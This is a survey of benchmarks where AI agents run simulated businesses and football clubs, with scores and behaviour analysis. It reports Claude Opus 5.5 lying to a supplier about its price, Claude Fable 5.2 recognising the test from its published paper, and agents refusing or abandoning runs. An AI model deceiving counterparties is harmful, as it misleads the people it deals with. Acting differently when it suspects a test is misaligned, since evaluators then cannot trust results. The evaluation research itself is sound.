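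Negotiation also gives the agent a reason to lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received, and the competitor matched it. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or its reasoning shows it made up the number on purpose. By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it still made far more money than Opus 5.5.

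The score is now only the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts. The agent learns this from its opening instructions. A sensible agent would let its stock run down in the last weeks and collect all the cash from the machine before the year ends. The bankruptcy rule has hardly changed.

In the second version, every agent that stays solvent gets the full year. Under the old limit of 2,000 messages, an agent that used messages to check its stock carefully had fewer days to trade. A year now takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. Andon Labs normally averages five runs per model. It reports 60 to 100 million tokens of output per run, but that would be nearly 20,000 tokens per message, so the figure probably includes the text that the model reads.

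*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a brief online summary of the benchmark, reports a new context limit of 69,000 tokens, more than twice the old one. The harness still cuts the history automatically when it exceeds the limit. According to the summary, the agent also pays $100 per million tokens for the text it writes. If so, long deliberation costs the agent money in the simulation, which gives it some reason to keep its reasoning short.

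### Scores up to November 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with a balance of just over $8,000, while Futurism reported just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. Russia reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July, and GPT-6 Astra had raised it to $15,515 by 23 September. The highest score in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item of 15 November, is $16,484 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, roughly double the best balance in February.

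| Model | Average final balance | Date of the figure (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 15 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 23 September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 24 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 23 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 23 September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 24 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15 November |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 23 September |
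| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 24 September |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | 23 September |

The table omits some of the top ten models. Fable 5.2 was twelfth in November, so at least five models missing from the table must have scored higher. The 24 September figures are averages of six runs instead of five. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for Astra alone, so more runs could easily change their order.

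In September, Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the successive record results and found a rise of $822 a month. Individual developers have progressed less steadily. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, made slightly less than GLM-5.2, while the Grok models went from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7.

The ranking does not take into account the cost of running each model. Andon Labs paid $810 per run for Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which reached 93 per cent of Astra's score.

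According to Andon Labs, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year. In the first version of the benchmark, every model became much less active after about day 120. The best models also get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Staying active no longer seems to be the main difficulty, at least for the leading models, and a good part of the remaining difference between models may come from what they pay for stock.

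### An estimate of good play

The designers deliberately left the score, a bank balance, without a maximum, unlike a percentage of correct answers. An agent can stock items far more valuable than snacks. For scale, the company estimated what a good strategy would earn in a year. Epoch AI reports the figure as roughly $63,000 and describes it as what "a strong human strategy could reach". It adds that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

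The $63,000 estimate doesn't show that a skilled shopkeeper would beat Gemini 4 Carbon, because the company calculated it and did not measure it on people. The model's balance is about 26 per cent of the estimate, a gain of about $44 a day compared with the more than $170 a day the estimate would require. This gap shows only that the designers see a lot of room for improvement. The one human run of February 2025 doesn't show whether a skilled shopkeeper would do better either, because it was short, used an easier version of the game and allowed no chance to practise.

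### A model that had read the paper

Later models may learn about a benchmark's published design in training. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, according to a company post that 新智元 relayed in November. It recalled from the paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected, often correctly, that the event was part of the test. Inc. Russia had already reported in July, when Opus 5 set its record, that the researchers acknowledged that the models they had tested recognised the simulation.

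Fable 5.2 remembered the paper but still did not come close to the top. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for its goods. It also struggled to keep track of what it had learned during the run. The company attributed only part of the poor result to caution. Fable 5.2 could not have learned from the paper which wholesaler was cheap, and the paper does not list the three numbers for each product, so the model still had to work these out from its own sales.

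## Simulated firms with hidden conditions and delayed results

An agent that sets a bad price in Vending-Bench sees weak sales the next morning, but managers often wait much longer to learn whether they were right. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *YC-Bench* that a real firm has to take risks without knowing the outcome for some time, and sometimes accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In their benchmark, released in April 2026, the agent manages a start-up that does contract work. In June, researchers at Princeton University released CEO-Bench, in which the agent runs a software company. In July, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) released *MerchantBench*, in which it runs an online shop.

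In each of these firms, the agent cannot see some of the facts that decide its results, and many effects of its decisions arrive late. The researchers tested models available up to the summer of 2026. They did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which have since set records on Vending-Bench.

### A software company with 26 customer groups

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs NovaMind, a simulated company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends early if its balance falls below zero. The score is the cash left after 500 simulated days. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, the agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. The agent works by writing short Python programs, and one program can look up thousands of customers and give each a different discount. The agent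 sets prices and usage limits, buys advertising and server capacity, pays for support and product development, and negotiates with large clients.

A shop that buys a can of cola usually gets its money back within weeks. NovaMind pays its costs every day but collects each customer's subscription fee only every 30 days. Research projects take even longer to pay off, and the agent funds them without knowing when they will finish or how much they will improve the product.

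The simulator divides customers into 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum standard of quality. These are not in the database, so the agent has to infer them from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network.

What the agent learns can also go out of date. Customers' tastes drift, and the economy expands and contracts, though the agent sees only averages for past periods. From time to time a competitor raises the quality that customers expect. The increase is partly random, but it can also depend on how much NovaMind has improved its product. In the standard setting, one move by the competitor can raise expectations by 20 to 50 per cent of NovaMind's accumulated improvement. When the researchers removed the competitor in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much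 easier. The competitor is a formula, whereas agents in E-Commerce Bench and FM-Bench compete with one another.

### A price cut and its consequences

The effect of a price cut depends on how the simulated customers decide. The quality that a customer requires rises with the price. On each billing date, the customer keeps a subscription only if the quality they experience is at least the quality they require, and cancels if no plan passes this test. Between billing dates, the simulator tracks satisfaction:

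today's surplus = quality experienced − quality required at the current price

satisfaction = λ × yesterday's satisfaction + (1 − λ) × today's surplus

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that customers change their opinion more slowly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that NovaMind has 4,000 subscribers who pay $25 a month and servers with room for 5,000. The agent cuts the price to $20. Everyone requires less quality at the lower price, so people who had thought the product too poor for $25 start to sign up. A month later there are 5,500 subscribers, and monthly revenue is on course to rise from $100,000 to $110,000. An agent that looked only at revenue would consider the price cut a success.

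But the servers now carry 10 per cent more than they can handle. The overload makes outages more likely and the service worse for all subscribers, including those who were content at $25. Suppose that for three subscribers in ten the daily surplus drops from +1 to −1, and that λ is 0.9. Their satisfaction turns negative on the seventh day. They then file more support tickets and damage the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers. But they don't cancel until their next billing date, which may be almost a month away. When they do, 3,850 subscribers remain and monthly revenue is $77,000, well below where it started.

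By this time, nearly two months may have passed since the price cut. A competitor may have launched something in the meantime, or the economy may have slowed, so the agent has to work out why the customers left. It could have avoided the loss by buying more server capacity when it cut the price. An agent that handles pricing and servers as separate tasks is likely to overlook the need for that extra capacity.

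### Results in CEO-Bench

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times from the same random seed, the number that sets a simulator's random events. They report final cash only for each model's best run. The table comes from the latest version of their results.

| Model | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Final cash, best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
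| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $70,620 | 414 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | $64,459 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | $59,625 | 286 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 | $54,327 | 377 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $43,598 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $38,166 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,260 | 401 |
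| GLM 5.1 | 3 | $0 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | $0 | 136 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | $0 | 137 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 | 36 |
| Fixed-rule program | – | $15,756,408 | – |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with, and all three also went bankrupt at least once. Judging by the survival figures, Fable 5 went bankrupt on day 385 of its worst run and Opus 4.8 on day 134. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two runs and made more than $11 million in the other. Counting only the best run favours models that take large risks, because their failures don't lower their scores. The three models that never went bankrupt also managed poorly. Even in its best run, Qwen 3.7 Max lost 63 per cent of its starting money.

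Press reports give much higher figures from an earlier version of the results. The Decoder reported best runs of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is now $33,260. The fixed-rule program has the same score in both versions, so a general change in the simulated market is unlikely to explain the drop. With three runs per model, luck can change the best result substantially. In the earlier version, Fable 5 also refused to continue in one run, and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in its place in the other two.

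### The fixed-rule program and the ceiling

The program in the last row of the table does not use a language model. It sets its prices once and serves a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $200 a day on general development, and from day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. Once a week it adjusts server capacity by at most one level, based on recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops its optional spending. It does no market research and never negotiates. Three models beat it in the earlier results, but none does in the latest version.

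The program had help that the agents lacked. The researchers tried 24 configurations in the same simulated market and reported the best one. The program also looks up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's own table, whereas an agent has to work it out from past sales. A newcomer to this market could not have written down the winning rule on the first day. But the result shows that a steady policy, without any sophisticated analysis, could make more than $15 million, and no agent did as well in three attempts.

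The researchers also estimated a ceiling of about $2.2 billion. They assumed that the company reaches all 26 groups, charges the highest price each will pay and keeps its customers through all 16 billing dates. This gives $6.69 billion in revenue and, after about $2.16 billion in costs, $4.53 billion in cash. They then multiplied by 0.49, a factor chosen by judgment, to allow for slow negotiations, delays in finding customers and unresolved complaints. The plan also starts ten research projects on the first day for a total of $9.2 million, when the company has only $1 million. The researchers call the figure a rough guide to the room for improvement and do not claim that any strategy could reach it. The fixed-rule program is a more useful comparison because its result comes from an actual run.

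### What the more successful agents did

In its best run, Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for development, advertising and servers. Claude Opus 4.7 reacted to setbacks mainly by spending less and waiting. In Vending-Bench, careful restocking usually brings steady gains, but a new subscription company that tries to protect its cash may never attract enough customers to cover its costs.

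The researchers looked for habits that went with success, mostly by comparing Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three models that did badly:

- The stronger models were better at uncovering hidden facts. They put more of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group than the 20 per cent expected from random choice, and the weaker models put in less.
- Their forecasts of cash four weeks ahead were more accurate.
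- They planned for several possible futures, which the researchers measured partly by how often the word "if" appeared in their notes.
- They aimed their spending at particular customer groups. Fable 5 devoted 88 per cent of its development money to such improvements, Opus 4.8 51 per cent and Grok 4.20 11 per cent.

In the earlier version, the fourth measure was how quickly a model noticed a competitor's move. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored above the average of the other models on all four original measures. GPT-5.5 has since fallen below its starting balance, so these habits predict the final result poorly, at least for that model.

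Counting the word "if" is a crude way to measure planning, and a comparison of five models can't show which habit caused the success. The evidence on targeted spending is somewhat stronger because it fits the simulator's rules, which let the competitor copy general improvements more fully than improvements for one group. The fixed-rule program, which outperformed every agent, also spends 97 per cent of its development money on a single group.

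The programs the agents wrote show more clearly how they dealt with hidden facts. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by joining date and plan. Of the customers who had joined in the first 70 days and were due to renew, 71 per cent on one plan had cancelled, compared with 3 per cent on another. Opus 4.8 used these rates to predict the following week's income. Even so, it lost all its customers during the run and finished with $2.4 million, less than a fifth of Fable 5's total.

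To test whether the task's length made it difficult, the researchers also asked agents to maximise cash over only 50 days. No model finished above $1 million, and the researchers concluded that agents coordinate decisions poorly even over short periods. In 50 days, though, a company with monthly billing has little time to recover the cost of finding customers. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 did make a profit in the earlier version. An agent could also have limited its losses by spending very little, so the results do suggest poor judgment, but they don't show how much of the difficulty of a 500-day run comes from its length.

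### Coding harnesses lowered the scores

The main CEO-Bench results come from a simple harness that gives the agent a command line and tools to read and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's history, leaving only the agent's instructions and a memory file the agent can edit. The researchers built this harness after finding that two open-source alternatives, OpenCode and Pi, did not manage context reliably over 500 days.

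They then ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less money. The earlier version of the study found the same for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in software engineering instructions made the agents less active as managers, but they could not fully inspect the tools, and differences in how the tools handle old context might also matter. The size of the loss is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied so much within one harness, but all four models ended with less money in these tools.

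Shi and colleagues found that a more elaborate harness can also help. They tested eight models with ReAct, a minimal loop around the shop's tools, and with Hermes, which adds code execution, planning, long-term memory and written procedures that the agent can revise. Average final assets were 53 per cent higher with Hermes. Qwen3.7-Max almost tripled its result, while Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse. The effect of the extra features therefore varies by model, and a poor score in one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

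### A start-up with dishonest clients

The main hidden fact in YC-Bench is that some clients understate how much work a job requires, which is simpler than in CEO-Bench, where the agent has to infer what many customers want. The agent runs a start-up with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. It chooses jobs, assigns employees to them and advances the clock, but it cannot hire or dismiss anyone. At typical salaries, the opening balance would cover a little over four months of pay, and salaries rise with every completed job.

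About a third of the jobs come from dishonest clients, who offer attractive fees. Once the agent accepts such a job, the amount of work at least triples while the deadline stays the same. A staff of mid-range employees can complete roughly 320 units of work a day, so a job of 800 units would take them two and a half working days, within a one-week deadline. If the job grows to 2,400 units, they need seven and a half days and miss the deadline. The company then receives nothing and pays a penalty of 35 per cent of the advertised fee. It also loses prestige, which it needs to qualify for better-paid jobs.

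Each successful job for an honest client builds trust with that client and slightly reduces trust with all the others. Trust can eventually halve the work required on a client's later jobs, so a good strategy is to find one or two honest clients early and stay with them. Always taking the best-paid job on the market brings in dishonest clients and builds too little trust with any one client, even though each choice looks sensible at the time.

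The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad that the harness shows it every turn. He et al. ran 12 models with three random seeds each. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Two more models made a profit on average, and the other seven finished below $200,000. GLM-5 cost about $8 per run, compared with $86 for Opus 4.6.

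| Model, in order of average final funds | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Notes written per 100 turns | Jobs inspected per job accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 5.6 | 1.10 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10.6 | 1.43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.64 |
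| Qwen 3.5-397B | 2 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2 | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

### What note-taking predicted

He and colleagues call use of the scratchpad the strongest predictor of success. The three best models all wrote notes often, and only one of the other nine did. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between note-taking and final funds is about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the nine models below the top three, it is only about 0.33, so the pattern mostly reflects a difference between the best three models and the rest. It doesn't show that more notes would have helped, because capable models may both write more notes and make better decisions for other reasons.

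The content of the notes seems to matter more than their number. In two-thirds of the runs, the model kept no list of clients to avoid. The top three models wrote down which clients' jobs grew after being accepted, and took such jobs at a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. Half the models accepted dishonest jobs more often than if they had chosen at random.

Forgetting can't fully explain this, because the agent has a command that lists its past successes and failures with each client. One call would have shown it which clients to avoid, and its instructions included checking. He and colleagues attribute 47 per cent of bankruptcies to dishonest clients. That figure can't be a simple share of the 14 bankruptcies in the table, since six would be 43 per cent and seven would be 50, but dishonest clients were the most common cause of failed jobs.

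Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest case of notes not helping. In one run it wrote a correct formula for checking whether the staff could finish a job in time, and a rule to do one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any. Across its runs it averaged seven jobs in progress, and 41 per cent of its failed jobs would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. Part of the cause was the instructions' advice to run several jobs at once when possible, which Opus 4.6 learned from experience to ignore. Training Sonnet 4.6 to write more notes would not have solved the problem, because it already had the right rule and did not follow it.

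Grok 4.20 also recorded its situation accurately but failed to act on it. It noted that its money would last only another month, and with six days of funds left, it accepted a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, hardly reflected. It repeated the same four commands each turn and failed all 12 dishonest jobs it accepted, but it completed enough honest work to finish with an average of $394,000. Even Opus 4.6 once took a job from a client it had listed as one to avoid.

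A longer history did not reliably help. He et al. gave four models 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of history. Three did best with 30, and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds more than doubled when its history grew from 20 turns to 30. The tests of GPT-4o mini in Vending-Bench also found that more history could make an agent worse.

### An online shop with late refunds

The main facts that MerchantBench hides from the agent are each product's future demand and how likely it is to lead to refunds and bad reviews. The agent chooses what to sell from 98,843 real product records from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace owned by Alibaba, where several of the researchers work. The simulator uses each product's actual daily demand from June 2025 to May 2026, including the peaks around shopping festivals. The agent has 26 tools, acts twice a day for a simulated year, and can list up to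 50 products at a time.

The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders an item, the shop buys it from a supplier, who sends it on. If an item costs 20 yuan and sells for 35, the shop pays the 20 immediately but receives the 35 only after delivery and a further wait of up to a week. The whole process can take almost 12 days even without an unusual delay. With its opening cash of 2,000 yuan, the shop can pay for at most 100 such orders at a time. If a price cut attracts more, the extra orders fail and the shop is fined 5 yuan for each, so a popular product can lead to fines before a new shop has received any revenue.

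Refunds and reviews also arrive late, and they can affect unrelated products. A new shop has a rating of 4.0. One early bad review lowers this to about 3.7, which cuts demand for everything in the shop by 20 per cent. The rating formula implies that three normal orders would restore full demand. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max responded to such a review by repricing 40 products. The three human participants dealt with risky products more precisely, removing the product that had caused the trouble and looking for a similar one to keep its customers.

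### Three beginners and eight models

Shi and colleagues carried out 48 runs of one simulated year each, three for each combination of eight models and two harnesses. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with average assets of 59,460 yuan, 27.3 per cent of the human average of 217,610 yuan. The human participants had never run an online shop, and each played one simulated year through a dashboard over five calendar days.

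Only three people took part, and they used a different interface from the agents and had nights between sessions to think about their shops. The figure for the best agent is also uncertain, because the standard deviation of Qwen3.7-Max's results was 55 per cent of their average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average across both harnesses and was much more consistent in ReAct. Still, the gap is large, and professional knowledge is unlikely to explain it because the participants lacked experience.

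The people sold far more than the agents without making more on each sale. They handled an average of 9,442 orders at a profit of about 23 yuan each, while the best agent handled 1,929 at about 29 yuan each. Of the people's orders, 12.5 per cent went wrong, a rate within the agents' range. The people expanded as their cash grew, tried more expensive products and returned to cheaper ones when an experiment failed. They also adjusted their products to the season. In June 2025 their average product was in greater demand than 56 per cent of the catalogue, and by December and January this had risen above 80 per cent.

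A fixed-rule program did poorly in this market. It checked the shop daily, removed products that had not sold for a week or had supplier problems, and replaced them using keywords from a market report. It finished with 24,480 yuan, and 10 of the 16 combinations of model and harness finished with more. The program kept all 50 product places filled all year, but demand for its products stayed close to average. The agent in this shop had to keep looking for new products, whereas a good policy in CEO-Bench could stay almost unchanged for 500 days.

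### How agents stopped managing

Shi and colleagues describe several ways agents gradually lost control of the shop. Some became less active. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used the shop's tools in 68 per cent of its twice-daily turns in the first three months, but in only 23 per cent in the last three. The human participants used them in every turn. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that its shop could not recover. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns, although it still had useful actions available.

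Other agents kept working but did less and less of the job. As Qwen3.7-Max became less active, supplier checks rose from 14 to 34 per cent of its tool calls. It responded when a supplier changed a price or withdrew a product, but rarely looked for new products or reconsidered its own prices. Each turn might have seemed reasonable because it dealt with a real event, but the shop missed the seasonal changes in demand.

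Some agents ignored late feedback. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left products unchanged after customers returned them, and Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it longer. In the runs that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it. Kimi's average result was still mediocre, so running a successful shop took more than recognising bad products.

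Memory could make a mistake last longer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. In this simulator each product has its own demand, so removing one does not raise demand for the others. The agent kept acting on its theory, and the shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered that the simulation ended on day 285 and stopped filling empty places on day 282, with 83 days left. It noticed the error only when the simulation continued past day 285.

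These declines do not explain the whole gap between agents and people. Qwen3.7-Max also became less active with Hermes, yet that combination made more money than any other. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct remained active almost all year and made more than 7,000 tool calls, close to the human average of 8,311, but finished with less than a fifth of the assets people had. Agents that used their tools more and tried more products tended to earn more, though results varied widely. Preventing agents from giving up would probably help the weakest runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol would still need to choose better products and sell many more of them.

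## Benchmarks in which agents trade and compete with each other

The competitor in CEO-Bench is a formula. When language models run the rival firms, an agent's score also depends on which models they are. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market with two roasting firms. In the main runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 always ran the second roaster, with the same settings and instructions. That firm earned about $15,700 when the first roaster did nothing and about $10,300 when it followed fixed rules, but lost about $400 when Claude Opus 5.5 ran the first roaster.

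### A coffee market with six agents

Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA released CoffeeBench in June 2026 and have since updated it with newer models. In the benchmark, two farmers grow coffee, two roasters roast it and two retailers sell it to simulated consumers. A separate agent runs each firm, starting with $7,000, and tries to maximise that firm's net income over 90 simulated days.

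An agent sells goods by posting a listing with an asking price. Buyers reply with offers that state a price, a quantity and a payment period of up to 90 days, and the seller accepts or rejects each one. There are no formal counter-offers, so the agents haggle through repeated offers and private messages. Each action takes 30 simulated minutes, so an agent can take at most 20 a day. Roasted coffee spoils after 21 days, and a firm goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Any firm may trade with any other, including its direct rival.

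The agents have to find out for themselves whom to trust. One farm produces more cheaply than the other but delays 35 per cent of its shipments, and in 30 per cent of them it delivers only 60 per cent of the agreed quantity.

Each model in the table runs the first roaster, and Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms at a lower reasoning setting. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| First roaster | Net income | Revenue | Gross margin |
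|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $35,560 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $45,778 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $37,276 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $28,272 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $22,823 | 28% |
| Fixed-rule program | $3,163 | $20,735 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $24,872 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $32,338 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $23,125 | 8% |
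| Program that only waits | −$2,806 | $0 | 0% |

Sonnet 5.5 leads Astra by less than half the standard deviation of Sonnet 5.5's results, so their order could easily change. Opus 5.5's position is also uncertain, since it earned $12,194 in a different harness. The top two lead most of the others by much more than these variations.

Both leaders sold at high prices, but only Sonnet 5.5 also bought at low ones. Its offers to farmers averaged 15 per cent below the asking price, compared with 2 to 9 per cent for the other models. It paid about $4 per kilogram of unroasted coffee, while the others paid $5 to $7. Roasting costs $3 per kilogram and removes 15 per cent of the weight, so a kilogram of ordinary roasted coffee costs (4 + 3) ÷ 0.85 = $8.24 with $4 beans and $10.59 with $6 beans. At a selling price of $15, the cheaper beans raise the profit per kilogram from $4.41 to $6.76, or by about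 half.

Much of this gain came from the farmers, who together earned $3,100 in Sonnet 5.5's runs and $10,500 in Astra's. The six firms earned a total of $44,000 with Sonnet 5.5 as the first roaster, about $10,000 less than with Astra. Sugiura and colleagues point out that hard bargaining works well here because the farmers have only two buyers. In a market with dozens of roasters, a farmer could ignore low offers and the ranking might change.

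In 30-day runs, the researchers also switched the five background agents to a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash. Astra's income rose from $3,046 to $7,437 and Sonnet 5.5's from $4,324 to $7,920, but the ranking of the five tested models stayed the same. Changing the role affected the ranking more, with Opus 5.5 the best farmer and Astra the best retailer.

### The same models alone and in one league

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *FM-Bench*, testing 15 models first against scripted opponents and then against each other. The agent manages a football club for 20 game years in a division of 16 clubs. It trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and picks the team, and the club's board can dismiss the agent. The simulation pauses for decisions 340 to 400 times. At each pause, the agent starts a new conversation with a summary of the club's situation,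 searchable records and a notebook it wrote itself.

A deterministic program calculates the score, so no person or language model has to judge the work. For a manager who completes all 20 years and leaves the club richer, the formula is:

score = 18 × ln(1 + *H* ÷ 60) + 10 × ln(1 + *V* ÷ 40) + 6 × ln(1 + *M* ÷ 80)

*H* is the club's total honours points, with 100 for a league title and 20 for a place in the top four. *V* is the increase in the club's net worth after inflation and *M* is the recent value of its squad, both in millions of the game's currency. Because of the logarithms, each further success adds less to the score. A first title adds 17.7 points for a club with no other honours, but another title adds only 1.6 for a club that already has 1,000 honours points.

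In the solo version, scripts of varying skill run the other 15 clubs. In the shared version, called the Arena, the 15 models and one script compete in the same league, and any player one club signs is unavailable to the rest.

| Model | Solo score (average of 3 runs) | Arena score (1 run) | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 39.7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 | 38.4 | 10 |
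| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 47.9 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.2 | 51.4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.8 | 50.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 80.7 | 32.8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 52.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 15.8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.8 | 40.8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 28.4 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.6 | 0.2 | 15 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.4 | 44.8 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 0.8 | 14 |

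Fable 5 won both versions, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth and MiniMax M3 rose from fourteenth to seventh. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.58. Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance, because the Arena results come from a single run and four models' solo scores varied by more than 20 points between runs.

An early lead was also harder to extend in the Arena, because rivals bid for the players that a leading club needed. In each of the four best solo runs, from some point on, the agent's club won every title. In the Arena, ten different models won the league at least once, and the champion kept its title only twice in 19 attempts. Fable 5 won just four titles but came first overall by building up its club's assets.

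Wang and colleagues compared the models' habits with their solo scores. Models with higher scores cut slow investments, such as new facilities, in the last four years (a rank correlation of 0.58). They also left less cash idle (0.50) and opened contract talks earlier (0.45). Fable 5 typically began talks 18 months before a contract expired. The amount of text a model processed had almost no correlation with its score. With 15 models, a correlation must reach about 0.52 to pass the usual test of significance, so only the first of the three passes. The other two are still plausible because they fit the game's rules. For example, cash beyond three years' wages counts towards the score at only 30 per cent of its value.

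Agents did not always follow this rule, even when they had written it down. In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook in year 10 that it should spend idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that its reserves counted for less than their full value. It still finished with about 2.1 billion unspent. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also failed to act on its own notes.

Six first-time players also tried the solo version. The board permanently dismissed four of them. The best of the six played for ten hours and scored 74.6, level with the model ranked thirteenth of 15. In MerchantBench, three beginners earned far more than any agent. How well agents do against untrained people therefore depends heavily on the simulation, and neither comparison includes experienced players.

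### Prices that agents did not learn

In FM-Bench, every seller has a hidden minimum price for a player and raises it after rejecting a bid. A scripted manager that can read the hidden data buys each player with its first offer. The median model made 30 offers for every player it signed, while Fable 5 made nine and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 73. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn the sellers' minimum prices even after hundreds of rejections.

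These totals show poor pricing, but they don't show whether an agent improved between year 1 and year 20. A low opening bid also makes the next one more likely to fail, so one early mistake can lead to a long string of rejections. Fable 5's figure is based on only roughly ten offers and one signing over 20 years, because it made about half an offer per season in the solo version.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures learning more directly by following repeat purchases from the same supplier. Its agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year, through festival promotions, storms and supply disruptions. The agent has no rival shops, and its suppliers only resemble agents, because fixed rules decide every price and acceptance and a language model just puts the decision into words. A persuasive agent therefore can't talk a supplier below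 its minimum price, though it might if a language model also set the price.

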